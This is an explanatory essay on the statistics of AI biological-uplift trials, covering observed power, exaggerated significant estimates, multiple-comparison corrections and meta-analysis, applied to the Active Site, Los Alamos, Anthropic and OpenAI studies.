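Some analysts take the effect that a trial observed, put it into the power formula and report the result as the trial's power. This "observed power" contains no information beyond the P value. Let z be the observed effect divided by its standard error, and let Φ(z) be the share of the bell curve that lies below z. For a one-sided 5% z-test,

P value = 1 − Φ(z)

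observed power ≈ Φ(z − 1.645)

The P value and observed power both depend only on z, so each determines the other. A P value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a P value of 0.20 to about 21%. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, and blaming low observed power for a null result only restates that the result was null. For the Active Site trial's primary outcome, the z-test's P value of 0.64 corresponds to an observed power of about 2%. It is this low because the AI arm did slightly worse than the controls, and it would have been just as low in a trial of 10,000 people with the same P value.

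A power calculation for a finished trial is informative when the assumed effect size comes from outside the trial, such as from a safety threshold. Hong and colleagues did this properly, taking only the base rate from their trial. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. At a base rate of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4% in the AI arm.

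Both figures look somewhat optimistic. The pooled z-test gives 33% and 67%. Fisher's exact test, which the team used, gives about 24% and 59% when the probabilities of all significant pairs of success counts are summed. The base rate is also uncertain because it comes from five successes. The z-test's power to detect an odds ratio of 2 ranges from 18% to 52% across the base rate's 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 14.7%.

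The trial would probably have missed a model that doubled the odds of success, and could easily have missed one that tripled them. But power describes what a trial was likely to detect before anyone saw the data. Afterwards, the confidence interval is a better guide because it also uses the result. Here the interval excludes a gain of 10.9 points, equivalent to an odds ratio of 3, even though the trial had only moderate power to detect it, but includes a gain of 5.8 points, equivalent to an odds ratio of 2.

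### Two readings of the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. They also write that low success rates in both arms limit what the trial can show. Readers can therefore quote the paper selectively, either for reassurance or to cast doubt on the result.

The two statements are compatible once we define "substantially" numerically. The trial supports the first reading, for the people and models it studied, if the word means 10 points or more, but it had too few successes to tell if the word means a doubling.

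The result counts somewhat against a doubling. The AI arm would have finished behind the controls only about 6% of the time if the models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, but more than 40% of the time if they had made no difference. A reader who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now favour no effect, but not confidently enough to settle a question about biological weapons.

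Neither reading is enough for a safety decision. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, because novices are becoming more familiar with models and developers are building better tools around them. A narrower interval from the same experiment wouldn't have removed that limit.

### What ten people per arm can show

Suppose a trial has ten people in each arm and no one in the control arm succeeds. Three successes in the AI arm give a one-sided P value of 0.105 in Fisher's test, and four give 0.043, so four is the minimum for significance. If the true success rate with the model is 40%, the AI arm gets four or more successes 62% of the time. For 90% power, the true rate has to be about 55%.

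Such a trial can therefore detect a model that turns a nearly impossible task into one that half of novices can do. But it is fragile, because a single lucky success in the control group raises the minimum needed for significance in the model group from four successes to six. A 40% success rate with the model then produces a significant result only 17% of the time.

A trial this small is much worse at ruling uplift out. If nobody succeeds in either arm and the AI arm has ten novices, the one-sided 95% upper limit for that arm's success rate is still 26%. A developer that reported this result for a dangerous task could not rule out that one in four novices would succeed with its model.

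Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost no control participant can complete, which suits this kind of comparison. However, they say that volunteers without AI mostly managed the protocol in their own pilot at Los Alamos. Experts also helped participants in both arms who got stuck, which may have hidden some uplift because an expert's help partly replaces what a model would have supplied.

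The pilot had five people per arm, and even its largest difference, three successes against one on the first attempt, gave a P value of 0.26. Four people in the AI arm and three controls finished within two attempts, but mass spectrometry later confirmed the intended product for only three of the four and two of the three.

The pilot was good at exposing ways a model can fail. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team switched to o1, which seemed to fix this, although some participants found its long answers slowed them down. One or two people are enough to reveal a problem like that, without a significance test.

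As a rule of thumb for larger descriptive studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making the AI arm about as large as one divided by the chance that a real attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the arm needs 100 people, so that the study can catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But an event with a 1% chance appears at least once among 100 people only 63% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 300 people. A single success also doesn't show that the model caused it. The rule helps to plan a search for rare events, but comparing the arms still requires its own calculation.

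### Why significant results from small trials exaggerate

In the trial with ten people per arm and no control successes, the smallest observed uplift that can be significant is 40 points. If the true uplift is 20 points, the trial gives a significant result 12% of the time, and those results average 43 points. Every significant result is therefore at least double the true uplift, even when the analysis is correct.

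This is the winner's curse, which Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), call a type M error, with M for magnitude. Their remedy is to assume a plausible true effect, taken from outside the study, and calculate how much a significant estimate would exaggerate it on average. For a one-sided 5% z-test, the answer depends only on the power:

| Power to detect the true effect | Average significant estimate, compared with the truth |
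|---|---|
| 90% | 1.07 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 5.8 times |

Gelman and Carlin also describe type S errors, in which a significant estimate has the wrong sign. A one-sided test for benefit can't show harm, so in an uplift trial this error means finding a significant benefit from a model that makes people perform worse.

If the models had truly doubled the success rate, a statistically significant result in the Active Site trial would also have exaggerated the effect. With five successes among the controls, the AI arm would have needed 13 to reach significance, a risk ratio of about 2.6.

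An exaggerated estimate is still some evidence of uplift. The reader should trust its direction more than its size, and should check the lower end of the interval before using the estimate in a risk calculation.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has run several controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The controls had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

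A graded plan gives more information than a yes-or-no result, but the groups are still very small. With ten people per group, a t-test has 90% power only if the true gain is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average person with Claude above about 92% of the controls. With eight people per group, the gain must be at least 1.5 standard deviations.

The default range in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has an upper end of 0.4 standard deviations. If the true gain were that large, a trial with ten people per group would detect it about 22% of the time. The statistically significant estimates would average roughly one standard deviation, two and a half times the true gain.

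Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notable. The uplift may well be real, since a model that writes fluently about biology could plausibly help a great deal with a written plan. But the size of the estimate is less reliable than its direction, and a written plan is much further from a weapon than cells in a dish are.

Results from groups this small can be good enough for deciding to add safeguards. If chance has exaggerated the uplift, the developer ends up more cautious than necessary. But the same results are a poor basis for leaving safeguards out, because most trials of this size would miss a moderate effect.

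### OpenAI's 2024 study and its correction

The best-known statistical dispute in this field concerns a similar study. In January 2024, Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*. They recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of ten.

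Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI called this a mild uplift and reported that none of the differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, objected the following month that the correction was too strict. The study had measured several aspects of the same performance, so its tests were far from independent. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that the experts' gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

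The Bonferroni correction keeps the false-positive rate across all tests below 5% whether or not the tests are independent, but when outcomes are closely related it pushes the rate far below 5% and reduces power more than necessary. If ten outcomes always agree, the ten tests are effectively one test, and dividing alpha by ten gives a false-positive rate of 0.5%. With 25 people per arm, that stricter threshold raises the smallest gain a trial can reliably detect from 0.84 to 1.13 standard deviations.

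Dropping the correction after seeing the results would have been no better. Naming total accuracy as the single primary outcome in advance would have made a correction unnecessary.

The argument over significance also drew attention away from the confidence interval. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure), the 95% interval for their gain would run from about −0.3 to +2.0 points. That range would include both no uplift and more than twice the observed gain, whichever significance threshold is used. The result would not show that GPT-4 was safe, and "mild" would describe only the estimate, not the range of effects compatible with the data.

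### What several trials could detect

The table uses 90% power and a one-sided 5% test for every trial, with Fisher's exact test for yes-or-no outcomes and a t-test for scores.

| Trial | People compared | Unit assigned | Outcome | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot | 5 per arm | Person | Finishing on the first attempt, base rate 20% | None |
| Anthropic's planning trials | 8 to 10 per group | Person | Graded plan | 1.4 to 1.5 standard deviations |
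| OpenAI, 2024 | 25 per arm, separately for experts and students | Person | Accuracy score | 0.84 standard deviations |
| Scale and SecureBio, alternating participants | 10 in total | Question | Accuracy | 1.0 standard deviation of individual uplift |
| Active Site, three core tasks | 76 and 77 | Person | Completing all three, base rate 6.6% | 18 points |
| Active Site, cell culture | 76 and 77 | Person | Completing the task, base rate 55.3% | 23 points |

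The entry for Los Alamos is "none" because even a model that made everyone who used it succeed would have produced a significant result only 74% of the time. In the other 26%, two or more of the five controls would also succeed, and no result in the AI arm could then reach significance.

In the row for Scale and SecureBio, the ten people are treated as a sample of novices in general, and the detectable uplift is measured in units of the spread in uplift from person to person. If that spread were 10 points, the detectable uplift would also be about 10 points.

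For any trial that compares average scores between two equal groups of n people, a reader can get a quick answer from

smallest detectable effect ≈ 4.1 / √n standard deviations

The true figure is slightly higher when the groups have fewer than about 20 people. The formula is a convenient check on the trials that developers now publish in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two such trials, one on creative biology and one on virology protocols. If a card reports a null result with n people per group, readers can use the formula to estimate how large an effect the trial was likely to detect.

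### Combining trials

One way to get more from small trials is to average their results. A meta-analysis gives each trial a weight equal to one divided by its squared standard error:

combined estimate = Σ (estimate / SE²) / Σ (1 / SE²)

The standard error of the combined estimate is the square root of 1 / Σ(1 / SE²). Analysts usually combine ratios on a logarithmic scale, where the Active Site trial's standard error is 0.65. Combining four trials with the same standard error would reduce it to 0.33. If the combined risk ratio were exactly 1, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.53 to 1.9, which excludes a doubling. The single trial couldn't exclude a doubling.

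That calculation assumes that all four trials estimate the same effect. If the true effect varies between trials, a random-effects analysis adds the between-trial variance, τ², to each trial's squared standard error. If τ is 0.4, a trial one standard deviation above the average has a risk ratio about 1.5 times as large. The interval then widens to between 0.47 and 2.1, which again includes a doubling. Four trials are far too few to estimate τ well, and an interval that accounted for this uncertainty would be wider still.

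Existing trials differ much more than repeats of one protocol would. They range from a three-day task at Los Alamos, with one model and expert help, to eight weeks of work at Active Site, with models from three companies and no expert help. Anthropic and OpenAI scored written answers, and there is no agreed way to convert those scores into success in a laboratory.

The Los Alamos pilot and the Active Site trial are too different to average, because the combined result depends heavily on the choice of scale. If an analyst uses the ratio scale to combine success within two attempts from the pilot with success on the three core tasks from Active Site, the pilot gets 70% of the weight, even though it had ten people and Active Site had 153. This happens because success was common in the pilot and rare at Active Site. If the analyst combines differences in percentage points instead, the pilot's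 weight falls to about 2%.

Published trials may also be a biased sample. If developers publish significant results and keep null results private, the average of the published trials will still exaggerate the effect. Developers with security concerns could still publish the number of people per arm, the success counts and the model version without describing the task.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report averages, standard deviations, group sizes and exact P values, and intraclass correlations where people belong to groups. It also recommends sharing data on individual participants, so that an analyst can define success consistently across trials, adjust for differences in experience, and check whether a result depends on how the original team analysed it. To support this last check, the guidelines cite evidence from the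 social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its estimate.

Planning trials together works better than trying to fix them afterwards. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a consortium could run large laboratory studies. Several sites could use the same tasks, time limits, success criteria and pinned model, each with its own controls. As with successive cohorts, the analysis would compare people only within their own site. If the effect were the same everywhere, five sites with 140 people each would supply the 700 people needed to detect a doubling from 6.6%. They would also give a first indication of how much the effect varies between laboratories.
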